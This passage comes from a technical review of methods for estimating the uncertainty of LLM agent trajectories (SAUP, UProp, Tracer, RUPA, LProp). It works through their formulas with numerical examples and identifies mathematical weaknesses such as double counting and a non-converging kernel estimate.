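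The input is also unclear, because the text describes the observation as a pair of distances while the algorithm uses their sum. The sum is the same for distances of 0.1 and 0.9, which suggest a relevant trajectory with an unhelpful search result, as for 0.9 and 0.1, which suggest a successful search for the wrong thing. The model also assumes that each observation depends only on the current state, which is doubtful because successive values of Dₐ cover mostly the same text. The model can therefore count one irrelevant page several times as new evidence that the agent is off course.

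In the ACL version, the hidden states "serve as situational weights", but a state is a category and the formula needs a number. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) had to convert states into numbers when they built similar scores for tool-using agents in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. They had no labelled steps, so they fitted three states without labels, ordered them by average distance, and used the expected severity as the weight. If being on course had a weight of 1 and being off course a weight of 3, the last steps in the two-state example would have weights of 1.07 and 1.68. They do not regard their version as a faithful reproduction, so its weak results on customer-service tasks are not evidence for or against the original.

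### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes three steps with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. With every weight equal to 1, the squares are 0.04, 0.64 and 0.09. Their mean is 0.257, and its square root is 0.507. The second step accounts for 83% of the sum of the squares.

Now suppose the second step was uncertain but on course, with a weight of 0.5, and the third was fairly confident but off course, with a weight of 2. The first keeps its weight of 1. The weighted uncertainties are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which give a score of 0.432. The third step now contributes 64% of the sum of squares and the second 29%. Because the formula squares the weights, halving a weight cuts that step's contribution to a quarter.

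SAUP's formula divides by the number of steps whatever the weights are, so it is not strictly a weighted average. Dividing by the sum of the squared weights instead would give 0.327 and would keep the score between the smallest and largest uncertainty. SAUP's score can fall outside that range. For example, three steps that each have an uncertainty of 0.3 and a weight of 2 give a score of 0.6. This makes sense if a trajectory that was off course throughout should score higher than one that stayed on course. But it also means scores are comparable only if the weights have the same scale in every trajectory. Bouchard and Chauhan rescaled the weights within each trajectory to stop its length from dominating the score. After this rescaling, the weights can show which steps were worst but not whether the whole run was unusually bad.

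### Averaging and accumulation

SAUP's formula averages step uncertainties, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as capturing their accumulation. Adding a fourth step with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a weight of 1 lowers the equal-weight score from 0.507 to 0.442. The table compares this result with those of other rules. The root sum of squares is SAUP's formula without the division by N.

| Rule | Steps at 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 | One more step at 0.1 | Seventeen more steps at 0.1 |
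|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP, equal weights | 0.507 | 0.442 | 0.217 |
| Root sum of squares | 0.877 | 0.883 | 0.970 |
| One minus product of confidences | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| Maximum | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

A new step lowers SAUP's score whenever its weighted uncertainty is below the current score. A step with an uncertainty of 0.1 would need a weight of about 5 to keep the score at 0.507. If the drifting coffee agent's five steps each had an uncertainty of 0.2, with weights of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 1, its score would rise to 0.387 at the fourth step and drop to 0.358 at the fifth, even though that is when the agent gives its wrong answer.

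A falling score is reasonable when later steps resolve earlier doubt. For example, an agent may be unsure which file contains a bug, but once it opens the right file and confirms the bug with a test, its initial uncertainty no longer matters. Averaging also avoids the product rule's penalty on long but routine tasks.

The same arithmetic hides an early error when later steps build on it without checking it. The security-camera agent could add any number of confident steps based on its inadequate definition, and each would lower the score. The bug-fixing agent's test has the same effect, because a confident step lowers the score whether or not it tests the earlier choice. Only large weights could distinguish the two cases.

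Other researchers have therefore moved away from averaging over all steps. In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that a few critical episodes cause most failures and that a global average gives them too little weight. Their score combines the largest step risk with the mean of the riskiest fraction of steps. Confident later steps can't lower the maximum, but they can lower the mean, because a fixed fraction of a longer trajectory contains more steps. *GRUET* (2026) tests scores that use only the first part of a trajectory, only the last part, or only the highest values.

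### What SAUP assumes

Zhao and colleagues do not derive the root mean square from a model of how tasks fail. They suggest that either it or the geometric mean may be better than the ordinary mean, partly because of robustness to outliers. But the geometric mean gives a lower value than the ordinary mean when uncertainties vary, while the root mean square gives a higher one. For uncertainties of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.363, the ordinary mean 0.433 and the root mean square 0.507. The root mean square is the most sensitive of the three to a single high value, so it is the least robust to high outliers, though this sensitivity may be desirable when one bad step can ruin a task.

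Measurement science has a formula that looks similar and does have a derivation. NIST's *Combining uncertainty components*, from the US standards institute, gives the law of propagation of uncertainty. When a result y depends on uncorrelated inputs xᵢ, the law is approximately

u²(y) = Σᵢ aᵢ² u²(xᵢ),

where u is the standard uncertainty of a quantity and aᵢ is the rate at which y changes with xᵢ. This is a sum, so another uncertain input can never reduce the total. If the inputs are correlated, the full law has a further term for each pair. The coefficients aᵢ come from the equation that links the inputs to the result. SAUP's weights occupy the same place, but there is no known equation linking an agent's steps to its success, so nothing fixes what a weight of 2 should mean.

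SAUP also assumes that the step uncertainties are accurate, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Because it multiplies each uncertainty by a weight, a confident mistake with an uncertainty of 0.05 contributes only 0.15 even at a weight of 3, while an ordinary on-course step with an uncertainty of 0.3 and a weight of 1 contributes twice as much. Situational weights therefore help least with the failures that motivated them, in which an agent goes confidently in the wrong direction. Tayebati and colleagues avoid this by taking the largest of several signals at each step, including token uncertainty, repetition and the mismatch between action and observation. A confident step can still score high if the agent is repeating itself or the result doesn't fit the action.

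## UProp: splitting a step's uncertainty into its own part and an inherited part

SAUP's formula does not specify how large a situational weight should be, and its hidden Markov model relies on steps labelled by hand. Duan and colleagues designed UProp to work without labels and to derive the influence of earlier steps from information theory. They base their trajectory score on an identity that holds for any sequence of decisions, but the score does not follow from that identity, and the printed formula can give a lower score when a confident step depends on an uncertain one.

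### The identity

Let x be the task and yₜ the agent's decision at step t. Before the run starts, the agent hasn't made any of the earlier decisions, and the uncertainty about yₜ is H(yₜ | x). Once the agent reaches step t, those decisions are known, and the uncertainty is H(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), which Duan and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty. Ordinary single-step estimators measure intrinsic uncertainty because they sample from the model with the history already in its input.

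The mutual information between yₜ and the earlier decisions is H(yₜ | x) minus the intrinsic uncertainty, and moving one term across gives

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ; y₁ … yₜ₋₁ | x).

The last term is what Duan and colleagues call extrinsic uncertainty, the part that step t inherits.

Suppose an agent fixing a bug opens one of two files at random, then edits the file it opened with probability 0.9 and the other one with probability 0.1. It is convenient here to measure entropy in bits, using logarithms to base 2, so that a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit (0.69 in the natural-logarithm units, or nats, used so far). Before the run, the agent is equally likely to edit either file, so the second step has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the first choice is known, the entropy is

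−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

The remaining 0.531 bits are inherited.

With more than two steps, the inherited part can be divided among the earlier decisions:

I(yₜ; y₁ … yₜ₋₁ | x) = Σᵢ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁ … yₜ₋₁, x).

This sum works backwards from the most recent decision, and each term counts only what later decisions have not revealed. If three steps all use the same randomly chosen file, the third step inherits 1 bit of uncertainty. The formula assigns the whole bit to step 2 and nothing to step 1, although the agent made the random choice at step 1. The individual terms therefore can't show where the uncertainty began.

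The main text of the paper also has an intermediate line that adds up what each earlier decision reveals on its own. In the three-step example, that gives 1 + 1 = 2 inherited bits, which is more than the step's total entropy of 1 bit. The derivation in the appendix avoids this mistake, and the final identity is correct.

### Dependence and damage

Mutual information measures how strongly one decision depends on another, and that dependence is not in itself harmful. An agent should usually edit the file it has just opened. If it chooses between two equally suitable files by coin toss and always edits the one it opened, the second step inherits a full bit of uncertainty, but the agent has done nothing wrong. An agent that tossed the coin again to choose which file to edit would inherit no uncertainty but would be a worse agent.

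The reverse case, a confident early mistake, is more worrying for a score meant to predict failure, and UProp misses it, as SAUP does. A decision can't pass on more uncertainty than it had, because I(yₜ; yᵢ | x) is never larger than H(yᵢ | x). Suppose the agent with the security-camera question always begins with the same inadequate search. Its first step then has zero entropy, so later steps inherit no uncertainty from it, however badly the search misleads the agent. UProp's identity measures uncertainty about what the agent will do and has no term for whether an action was right.

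Duan and colleagues call the inherited part "knowledge uncertainty" because it disappears once the earlier decisions are known. This is easy to confuse with epistemic uncertainty, which is about facts the model lacks. Lin and colleagues describe UProp as an epistemic measure that estimates the mutual information I(θ; y₁ … y_T | x) between the agent's decisions and latent factors θ about which the model is uncertain. But UProp's printed equations contain no such factors, and θ appears in them only as the fixed parameters of one model. With those parameters fixed, the two file choices carry zero information about θ, while the inherited uncertainty is 0.531 bits. Looking up the bug's location would be a sensible response to epistemic uncertainty, but inherited uncertainty disappears as soon as the agent opens a file, whether or not it has learned anything.

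### Observations that vary

The identity includes decisions but not observations because Duan and colleagues assume a deterministic environment, where the same decisions always produce the same observations. That is a fair approximation for their tests, in which agents typed commands into a fresh Linux system or looked up Wikipedia pages. It's less reasonable for an agent that talks to customers or uses a service whose answers change. Lin and colleagues list noisy, partial and stale observations as a distinct source of uncertainty, and credit Oh and colleagues with distinguishing it from the uncertainty of the agent's own actions.

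An AI travel agent might always check first whether a flight has seats, then book it if there are seats and search for another if not. If half of all flights are full, its second decision has an entropy of 1 bit before the run. The second decision inherits no uncertainty from the first, because the first is always the same. It also has none of its own, because the agent has already seen the result of the check, and sampling the model ten times gives ten identical actions. Both of UProp's parts are therefore zero, and they omit the 1 bit that came from not knowing whether the flight was full.

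An identity that allows for this needs a third term:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, o₁ … oₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ; o₁ … oₜ₋₁ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ; y₁ … yₜ₋₁ | x),

where oᵢ is the observation after step i. The middle term is what the observations reveal about yₜ beyond what the decisions do, and it contains the travel agent's missing bit. Leaving it out may do no harm in this example, since the agent is responding correctly to what it finds. It matters more if an unreliable tool sends the agent in a different direction on each run.

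### Theorem 1 and the double count

To score a whole trajectory, Duan and colleagues define its uncertainty as the entropy of the full sequence of decisions. The probability of a sequence is the product of each decision's probability given the earlier ones, so its entropy is a sum:

H(y₁ … y_T | x) = Σₜ H(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x).

Every term on the right is an intrinsic uncertainty. For the agent with two files, the sum is 1 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits.

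UProp estimates a different sum, in which each step contributes both its intrinsic and its inherited uncertainty. By the identity, these two parts add up to H(yₜ | x), the step's uncertainty before the run. In the example, this is 1 bit for each of the two steps, so the total is 2 bits.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that the average of the second sum over sampled trajectories converges to the trajectory's entropy as the number of samples grows. The proof first shows that this average has the expected value Σₜ H(yₜ | x), which is correct if the inherited terms are exact. It then sets Σₜ H(yₜ | x) equal to the trajectory's entropy, but the two are equal only when the steps are independent and no uncertainty is inherited. Otherwise the sum is too large by the total inherited uncertainty. In this example that is 0.531 bits, so with more sampling the estimate would converge to 2 bits instead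 of 1.469.

The inherited part is counted twice because it was already included in an earlier step's uncertainty. In the example, uncertainty about which file to open contributes 1 bit at step 1, and 0.531 bits of it are counted again at step 2. The overcount grows as tasks get longer and steps depend more strongly on each other. The table extends the example to eight steps, each of which uses the same file as the previous step with the stated probability.

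| Probability of using the same file as the step before | Sum of the steps' entropies before the run | Entropy of the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| 0.9 | 8 bits | 4.28 bits |
| 1 | 8 bits | 1 bit |

The larger sum might still be a good warning signal. A doubtful choice that shapes seven later steps arguably deserves more weight than one that affects nothing else, and counting it again at each step gives it more. But this is a choice of weights, much like SAUP's. Information theory doesn't require it, so it needs to be justified by how well it predicts failure.

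One can estimate the entropy of the trajectory with less computation by averaging −log p over complete sampled runs, where p is the joint probability the model gave to all the decisions in a run. This takes no extra samples at each step and no estimate of the inherited part.

### Ten trajectories with ten samples per step

Calculating the inherited part exactly would require averaging the probability of yₜ over everything the agent might have done before. With ten candidate decisions at each of eight steps, there are 100 million possible sequences. Duan and colleagues follow only a few of them. At the first step they sample N decisions from the model, pick one at random and carry it out. They do the same at each later step, given the decisions already picked, until the agent gives an answer. This produces one complete trajectory with N − 1 unused alternatives at every step. They repeat the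 procedure Z times and average the scores.

With the default of Z = N = 10, an eight-step task takes 10 × 10 × 8 = 800 model generations, compared with 8 for an ordinary run and 80 for estimating the trajectory's entropy from ten complete runs. Duan and colleagues also tried smaller values, but they reduced only one of the two numbers at a time, so the setting with the fewest generations would still need 160 for this task.

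UProp carries out about 80 actions, and each trajectory has to start from the same state. This is simple with a disposable Linux system, but an agent that sends emails or makes payments would need a simulated copy of its environment. Otherwise, it might send the same message ten times. UProp also uses token probabilities for the intrinsic part of the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both SAUP and UProp as impractical for models that users can reach only through a commercial interface, where repeated samples or token probabilities are often unavailable.

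By default, UProp further reduces its effective sample by averaging only over the sampled trajectories that end in the answer being scored. The agent produces that answer in a separate run by always choosing the likeliest next token. If each of the ten sampled trajectories has a 0.2 chance of ending in that answer, two remain on average, and in 11% of tasks none do. The paper doesn't specify what the score should be when none remain. Disagreement among the final answers is a common sign of uncertainty, but it has no direct effect on the score because UProp leaves out trajectories with other answers.

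### Estimating what a step inherits

For a single trajectory, Duan and colleagues replace the mutual information with a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the distribution of yₜ given the previous decision that the agent actually made with the distribution of yₜ before the run:

D = Σ p(yₜ | yₜ₋₁, x) log [ p(yₜ | yₜ₋₁, x) / p(yₜ | x) ],

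where the sum runs over the possible values of yₜ. In the example with two files, opening the first file changes the probabilities of the next edit from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.531 bits. Averaging it over the possible first decisions gives the mutual information, so this step is sound.

The numerator is available from the samples, but the denominator p(yₜ | x) is not, because it averages over earlier decisions that the agent didn't make. Duan and colleagues approximate it by assuming that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. Let dₙ be the distance between the n-th sampled action at step t − 1 and the action that the agent took there. The approximation is

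p(yₜ | x) ≈ p(yₜ | yₜ₋₁, x) × Σₙ K(dₙ), with K(d) = (0.399 e^(−d²/2))ᴺ.

K is a kernel, a function that gives nearby samples more weight than distant ones. The constant 0.399 is 1/√(2π), from the formula for the bell curve. When this approximation goes into the divergence, p(yₜ | yₜ₋₁, x) appears above and below the fraction line and cancels. What remains is

estimated inherited uncertainty = −log Σₙ K(dₙ).

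The formula no longer contains the current decision yₜ, so the estimate depends only on how spread out the samples were at the previous step. An agent that nine times out of ten edits the file it opened and one that ignores what it opened have the same first-step samples, so they get the same estimate. The true values are 0.531 bits for the first agent and zero for the second.

The constant also makes the estimate positive when it should be zero. Duan and colleagues write that a previous step with only one possible decision passes on no uncertainty. All ten samples are then identical, so every distance is zero and each kernel value is 0.399¹⁰, or about 0.0001. The ten values add up to about 0.001, which gives an estimate of 6.9 nats. If distances run from 0 to 1, the largest possible estimate is 9.1 nats, reached when the nine unused samples are all as different as possible from the action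 taken. Identical samples therefore still produce three quarters of the maximum.

Omitting the factor 0.399 and averaging over the samples instead of adding them would fix this:

−log [ (1/N) Σₙ e^(−N dₙ²/2) ].

This version is 0 for ten identical samples and 2.2 nats for the most varied ones. It still does not involve yₜ. If the kernel is so sharp that only identical actions count, the formula becomes minus the log of the share of samples that match the action taken. On average, this is roughly the entropy of the previous step. For the agent with two files, that entropy is 1 bit, which is the most the first step could pass on, but the step actually passes on 0.531 bits.

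Theorem 2 states that the printed estimate converges to the true divergence as the number of samples, N, grows. But N is also the exponent of the kernel, so every kernel value shrinks as N increases. Identical samples give the lowest possible estimate, which is 6.9 nats for N = 10, 15.4 for N = 20 and 87 for N = 100. The true divergence can't exceed minus the log of the probability of the earlier decision, which is 0.69 nats for a fair coin toss. The estimate therefore grows without limit instead of converging. The proof multiplies the average over earlier decisions by the kernel without dividing by the kernel's total weight, and then replaces an average over samples with a sum.

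The distance between actions is another weak point. Duan and colleagues compare the text of the actions with a fuzzy string-matching tool, because calling a second language model for every pair would be too slow. The tool returns a similarity from 0 to 100, but they do not explain how they convert this into a distance. The scale matters because a distance of 20 reduces a sample's weight to almost zero, while a distance of 0.2 leaves most of it.

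The method also assumes that similar text leads to similar consequences, but it doesn't always. In a worked example from the agents' instructions, a search for "High Plains" finds only a note that the name has two meanings, while a search for "High Plains (United States)" finds the elevations the agent needs. The two search commands are about 70% similar as text, which is a distance of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that distance, the kernel still gives a sample 64% of the weight of an identical one.

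### Why the inherited share grows with each step

The paper gives the kernel estimate only for the immediately preceding step, but the trajectory score has one inherited term for every earlier step. Applying the same formula to each earlier step gives step t t − 1 inherited terms, each at least 6.9 nats when N = 10. The inherited part at step 8 is then at least 48 nats.

Duan and colleagues report that intrinsic uncertainty matters mainly in the first few steps and that inherited uncertainty dominates afterwards, which they take as a sign of how important propagation is. But the printed formula would produce the same pattern in an agent that inherits nothing. If every step had an intrinsic uncertainty of 5 nats and its sampled actions never varied, the formula would put the inherited share at 58% at step 2 and 91% at step 8. The exact inherited uncertainty need not grow from step to step.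 For example, when each step uses the same file as the step before with probability 0.9, every step after the first inherits 0.531 bits of its 1 bit of uncertainty.

### The length normalisation

Because the inherited terms pile up, longer trajectories get larger totals. Duan and colleagues correct for this by dividing each trajectory's total by a quantity λ. Write IUₜ for the intrinsic uncertainty of step t and EUₜ for its inherited uncertainty. Then

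λ = Σₜ (1 + EUₜ/IUₜ), and the score is Σₜ (IUₜ + EUₜ) / λ.

Let wₜ = 1 + EUₜ/IUₜ. Since IUₜ + EUₜ = IUₜ × wₜ, the score equals

Σₜ wₜ IUₜ / Σₜ wₜ.

This score is a weighted mean of the intrinsic uncertainties. Inherited uncertainty affects only the weights, so the score cannot exceed the largest intrinsic uncertainty in the trajectory.

Inherited uncertainty can also lower the score. Suppose two steps have intrinsic uncertainties of 1 and 0.5, and the second also inherits 1. The weights are 1 and 3, so the score is (1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.625. If the second step had inherited nothing, both weights would be 1 and the score would be 0.75. The agent with two files has the same problem even with exact values, since its score of 0.639 bits is below the plain mean of its intrinsic uncertainties, 0.734 bits.

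More inherited uncertainty at a step raises the score only if that step's intrinsic uncertainty is above the current score. UProp was meant to catch steps that have low intrinsic uncertainty but depend on an uncertain earlier choice, yet for those steps the inherited part lowers the score.

Steps with very low intrinsic uncertainty have an especially large effect on the score, because intrinsic uncertainty is in the denominator of the weight. Suppose three steps have intrinsic uncertainties of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.01 nats, and each earlier step passes on the minimum of 6.9 nats. The last step gets nearly all the weight, so the score is 0.016, compared with a plain mean of 0.40. If the last step had no intrinsic uncertainty, the formula would divide by zero.

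The next table compares two four-step trajectories to separate the effect of the normalisation from that of the kernel. In each trajectory, one step has an intrinsic uncertainty of 2 nats, and its sampled actions are as different as possible from the action taken. Each of the other three steps has an intrinsic uncertainty of 0.5 nats, which comes entirely from the wording of the agent's thoughts, and its sampled actions are identical.

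| Score | First step uncertain | Last step uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean intrinsic uncertainty | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| UProp as printed | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Corrected kernel, divided by λ | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Corrected kernel, divided by the number of steps | 2.56 | 0.88 |

The formula as printed gives a lower score when the uncertainty comes first and later steps build on it. In that case the score is barely above 0.5, the value it would have if all four steps were equally confident. This case still scores lower after the kernel is corrected. It scores higher if we divide by the number of steps instead of λ, as we would expect if uncertainty propagates. But then the score can again grow with the length of the trajectory, because a task with T steps has T(T − 1)/2 inherited terms.

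UProp nevertheless had a higher AUROC than averages of single-step measures in most of the tests by Duan and colleagues. The checks above concern the printed equations, and the code behind the tests may differ from them. With the inherited part removed, the printed score is the mean predictive entropy over the steps, which is also one of the baselines. Yet for GPT-4.1 Nano on the Linux tasks, UProp without the inherited part had an AUROC of 0.726 and the baseline had 0.768. This gap may mean that the code does differ from the equations, or that the restriction to matching answers matters a lot. The formula may instead be useful because it gives late and confident steps a large weight. Li and colleagues found that the last step alone can be a strong predictor of failure.

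### Code and later versions

UProp's code would show which formula its experiments used. Duan and colleagues posted their preprint on 20 June 2025 and promised to release the code. Over a year later, *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reported that no official implementation was available for either UProp or SAUP, and its experiments used versions rebuilt from the papers. Drexel University, where two of the UProp researchers work, lists the UProp paper as a preprint. There appears to be no corrected version, published review or reply that addresses the double count, the kernel constant or the normalisation.

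Anyone who rebuilds UProp therefore has to choose a distance scale, decide what to do when no sampled trajectory matches the answer, and either keep or repair the kernel. The number of samples, N, also changes the formula. *From Sequence to Structure* used three samples per query by default for methods that rely on repeated sampling. With N = 3, identical actions would give an inherited uncertainty of 1.7 nats per earlier step instead of 6.9, so the same trajectory would get different weights. *LProp* also uses UProp as a baseline, and results from such comparisons may reflect these choices as much as the original method.

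## Later models: dependency graphs and uncertainty passed on in the agent's context

SAUP and UProp both treat a trajectory as a sequence of steps, each with its own uncertainty, and the agent doesn't see the scores from either. RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents), which *From Sequence to Structure* introduced in August 2026, replaces the sequence with a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it seems to depend on. LProp, from November 2026, passes uncertainty forward to the next stage of the task, where new evidence can revise it. Tracer, an earlier method, keeps the sequence but adds warning signs that don't depend on the model's confidence, and RUPA uses similar ones.

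### Tracer: repetition, mismatches and the worst steps

Tayebati and colleagues built Tracer for conversations in which an agent helps a customer and calls tools, such as a booking system. The risk of step t is

rₜ = max(Uₜ, αDₜ, βAₜ, γCₜ),

where Uₜ is token uncertainty, Dₜ measures repetition, Aₜ is the mismatch between a tool call and its result, and Cₜ is the mismatch between the agent's message and the customer's reply. The weights α, β and γ are settings that the user chooses.

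Tracer calculates Uₜ by averaging −log p over the tokens, leaving out common function words, numbers and any token whose probability is above a threshold. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.4, the average over all ten is 0.10, but with a threshold of 0.5 Tracer's value is 0.92. Tayebati and colleagues interpret Uₜ as an unbiased estimate that includes epistemic uncertainty, their term for the mismatch between the model's token distribution and the true one. This interpretation doesn't hold for text that the agent samples from its own model, because the two distributions are then the same. Keeping only improbable tokens also biases the average upwards.

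Tracer measures repetition by comparing the agent's message with its recent ones, multiplying their similarity in meaning by the share of content words they have in common. An agent that checks flights to Rome and then to Milan should score lower than one that checks Rome twice, because the city changes. But Tracer ignores numbers here too, so looking up order 1041 and then order 1042 counts as using the same words.

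Tayebati and colleagues, who presented Tracer at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure based on the trajectory score. The score averages the risks of the K riskiest steps. They assume that the hazard at each step is at most c times its risk, for some constant c, and that the risks of the other steps add up to at most η. The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the hazards, so it is at most cKM + cη, where M is the expected mean of the K highest risks.

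The proof is sound, but confident mistakes make the bound useless. If a step with a risk of 0.05 can have a hazard of 0.5, c must be at least 10. With K = 4 and M = 0.5, the bound is then at least 20, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

### RUPA's graph

In RUPA, each user instruction, agent step, tool call and observation is a node. Seven types of links run from recent nodes to the agent's current step.

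| Relation | What it links the current step to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The event just before it | 0.35 |
| Latest | The most recent observation or user instruction | 0.75 |
| Repetition | An earlier step with very similar reasoning or tool use | 0.95 |
| Progression | An earlier step that it continues | 0.65 |
| Parallel | An alternative attempt at the same task | 0.45 |
| Feedback | An observation that signals a failure | 0.85 |
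| Goal alignment | The original task | None; RUPA uses a similarity score |

RUPA infers these links from text similarity and keywords. Words such as "therefore" and "next" indicate progression, "instead" and "another" indicate a parallel attempt, and "error" or "timeout" in an observation indicates feedback. The links may therefore differ from how the steps actually depend on each other. A step can rely on an earlier one without using any of these words, and a web page about error messages could produce a feedback link even though the search worked.

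The weight of a link from node i to step t is

wᵢₜ = ρ × strength × 0.8^(age − 1),

where age is the distance between the nodes and ρ is a reliability coefficient for the type of link. RUPA sets ρ from trajectories without outcome labels, giving a higher value to relations whose strength varies more compared with their average. This saves the cost of labelling, but a relation can vary a great deal and still have nothing to do with failure.

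Let Pᵢ be the uncertainty stored at node i, and let Qₜ be one minus the similarity between the current step and the task. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, RUPA calculates

Gₜ = Σᵢ wᵢₜ(Pᵢ + Qₜ) / Σᵢ wᵢₜ,

mₜ = Σₖ 0.75^(t − k) Pₖ / Σₖ 0.75^(t − k),

Hₜ = 0.7Gₜ + 0.3mₜ, and Rₜ = Uₜ + Hₜ.

Gₜ averages over the linked nodes, while mₜ averages over all earlier nodes and gives more weight to recent ones. Hₜ is the inherited uncertainty, and Uₜ is the step's own. Later steps then inherit Rₜ. The paper doesn't specify how to combine the step scores into one trajectory score.

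### An example with four nodes

Suppose node 1 is the user's question, with no uncertainty. Node 2 is an uncertain search with a score of 0.6, node 3 is an error message with an uncertainty of 0.9, and node 4 is a confident answer with an uncertainty of its own of only 0.1. Take ρ = 1 and Qₜ = 0, and count one link per pair of nodes. The feedback link from node 3 has a weight of 0.85, and the progression link from node 2 has a weight of 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. Then

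G₄ = (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.52 × 0.6) / (0.85 + 0.52) = 0.79.

The average over all earlier nodes is m₄ = 0.58, so H₄ = 0.73 and R₄ = 0.83. If the search had returned a useful page with no uncertainty, a "latest" link with a weight of 0.75 would replace the feedback link, and R₄ would be 0.33. The answer's confidence is the same in both cases. Unlike UProp's identity, RUPA accounts for what the agent observed.

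Because Gₜ divides by the total weight, the weights matter only relative to one another. If a step has a single link, that link's strength and age cancel out. The decay factor therefore reduces the effect of old uncertainty only when the step also links to newer nodes with lower values.

The score can also grow when nothing unusual happens. In a chain of ten agent steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.1 and linked only to the step before it, R rises from 0.10 to 0.74 because each step adds its own uncertainty to an average that already contains the uncertainty of earlier steps. RUPA therefore has some of the product rule's tendency to penalise long trajectories.

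Tests with the model MiniMax-M2.7 suggest that the links carry information. RUPA's average AUROC over three benchmarks was 0.718, compared with 0.681 with random links and 0.678 with no graph, though the paper gives no confidence intervals. Removing half of the links lowered the average by only 0.013. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, RUPA had an AUROC of about 0.85 among the trajectories with the lowest entropy, where token probabilities did no better than chance. RUPA may therefore help detect confident mistakes, which SAUP and UProp handle badly.

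### Confidence laundering

A monitor can use RUPA's score, but the agent's next step receives only the text in its history. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that this makes later steps overconfident. One part of a system usually passes a query, summary or answer to another without indicating how uncertain it is. The result looks finished, so the receiving part treats it as reliable.

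In one of their examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. Search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If the agent summarises the results as "Hans Zimmer composed the soundtrack", it has no reason at the next step to ask which composer the user meant.

Their formal argument is that a receiver can't recover an agent's uncertainty from its query alone. Suppose the agent gives three possible search queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. The entropies are 0.23 and 1.10, but the agent sends the first query both times, so any estimate the receiver calculates from that query alone must be the same in both cases.

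This proof applies most directly when the receiver is a separate component. A later step of the same agent usually also has access to the task and the earlier observations, so in principle it could recalculate the probabilities. The agent would still need a reason to do so, and recalculating takes extra computation.

Shi and colleagues tested how much of a model's uncertainty a receiver can recover from what the model passes on. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times using a web-search tool, and they labeled its uncertainty as high or low based on the spread of its answers. They then used a classifier to predict the label from what the model handed over. The classifier's AUROC was 0.618 from the answer alone, 0.667 with a numerical uncertainty score, 0.785 with a written description of the uncertainty, and 0.874 with the model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates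 internally while processing text.

These results concern whether the model's answers vary, not whether they are correct. The corresponding accuracies, which range from 0.703 to 0.893, are also hard to interpret. By one threshold in the paper, 79% of the questions had high uncertainty. If the classifier used the same threshold, always guessing "high" would have been about as accurate as using the written description (0.792).

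### LProp: carrying the alternatives forward

*LProp*, by largely the same research group, puts this argument into practice. A score of 0.3 signals that an answer may be wrong but doesn't show what else might be right. LProp therefore passes a list of candidate answers to the next stage. Each candidate comes with a probability and 64 numbers that summarise the model's hidden state when it processes that answer. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the list contains every option. For open questions, the model samples four answers, and an "other" category covers everything else.

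When new evidence arrives, LProp revises the probabilities:

new wᵢ ∝ [(1 − α)bᵢ + αpᵢ] × exp(sᵢ).

bᵢ is the inherited probability of candidate i, pᵢ is its probability based on the new evidence, and α controls how the two are mixed. The adjustment sᵢ comes from a small trained network, and ∝ means that LProp rescales the results to add up to 1. On yes-or-no questions, α is 0 and the network runs twice, once with the new evidence and once with a reference, such as the evidence already seen. The difference between the two outputs determines the adjustment, so old evidence isn't counted again. This difference also updates the 64 numbers.

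With α = 0, the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the new probability is proportional to the old one times the likelihood, meaning the probability of the evidence if candidate i is correct. The formula has exp(sᵢ) in place of the likelihood. LProp learns sᵢ from questions with known answers, so exp(sᵢ) is not guaranteed to equal the likelihood.

A recorded statistics question shows how a revision can work. The first stage gave the wrong option, D, a probability of 0.92 and the right one, B, a probability of 0.05. The model then wrote out a derivation, which raised B to 0.77, and a check of the derivation raised it to 0.87. The derivation changed the odds of B against D by a factor of about 63, and the check by a further 2.2. Uncertainty about the leading answer went from 0.08 to 0.23 and then to 0.13. It fell at the end because the check supported B, whereas SAUP's average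 can fall simply because another confident step follows. (The researchers picked this case after seeing the results.)

### LProp's experiments

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four question-answering datasets: BoolQ, StrategyQA, HotpotQA and the mathematics part of MMLU. The first stage received some evidence privately and passed on its candidates. The second stage then received more evidence on a fixed schedule. This setup tests belief revision well, but the second stage never had to decide whether to search again or ask someone.

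LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B it reached 0.796, against 0.704 for AUQ, a method that stores the agent's stated confidence and the reasons for it in the agent's memory. The smallest lead was on StrategyQA with Mistral-7B (0.616 against 0.534, with overlapping 95% intervals), and the largest was on MMLU with Mistral-7B (0.725 against 0.450).

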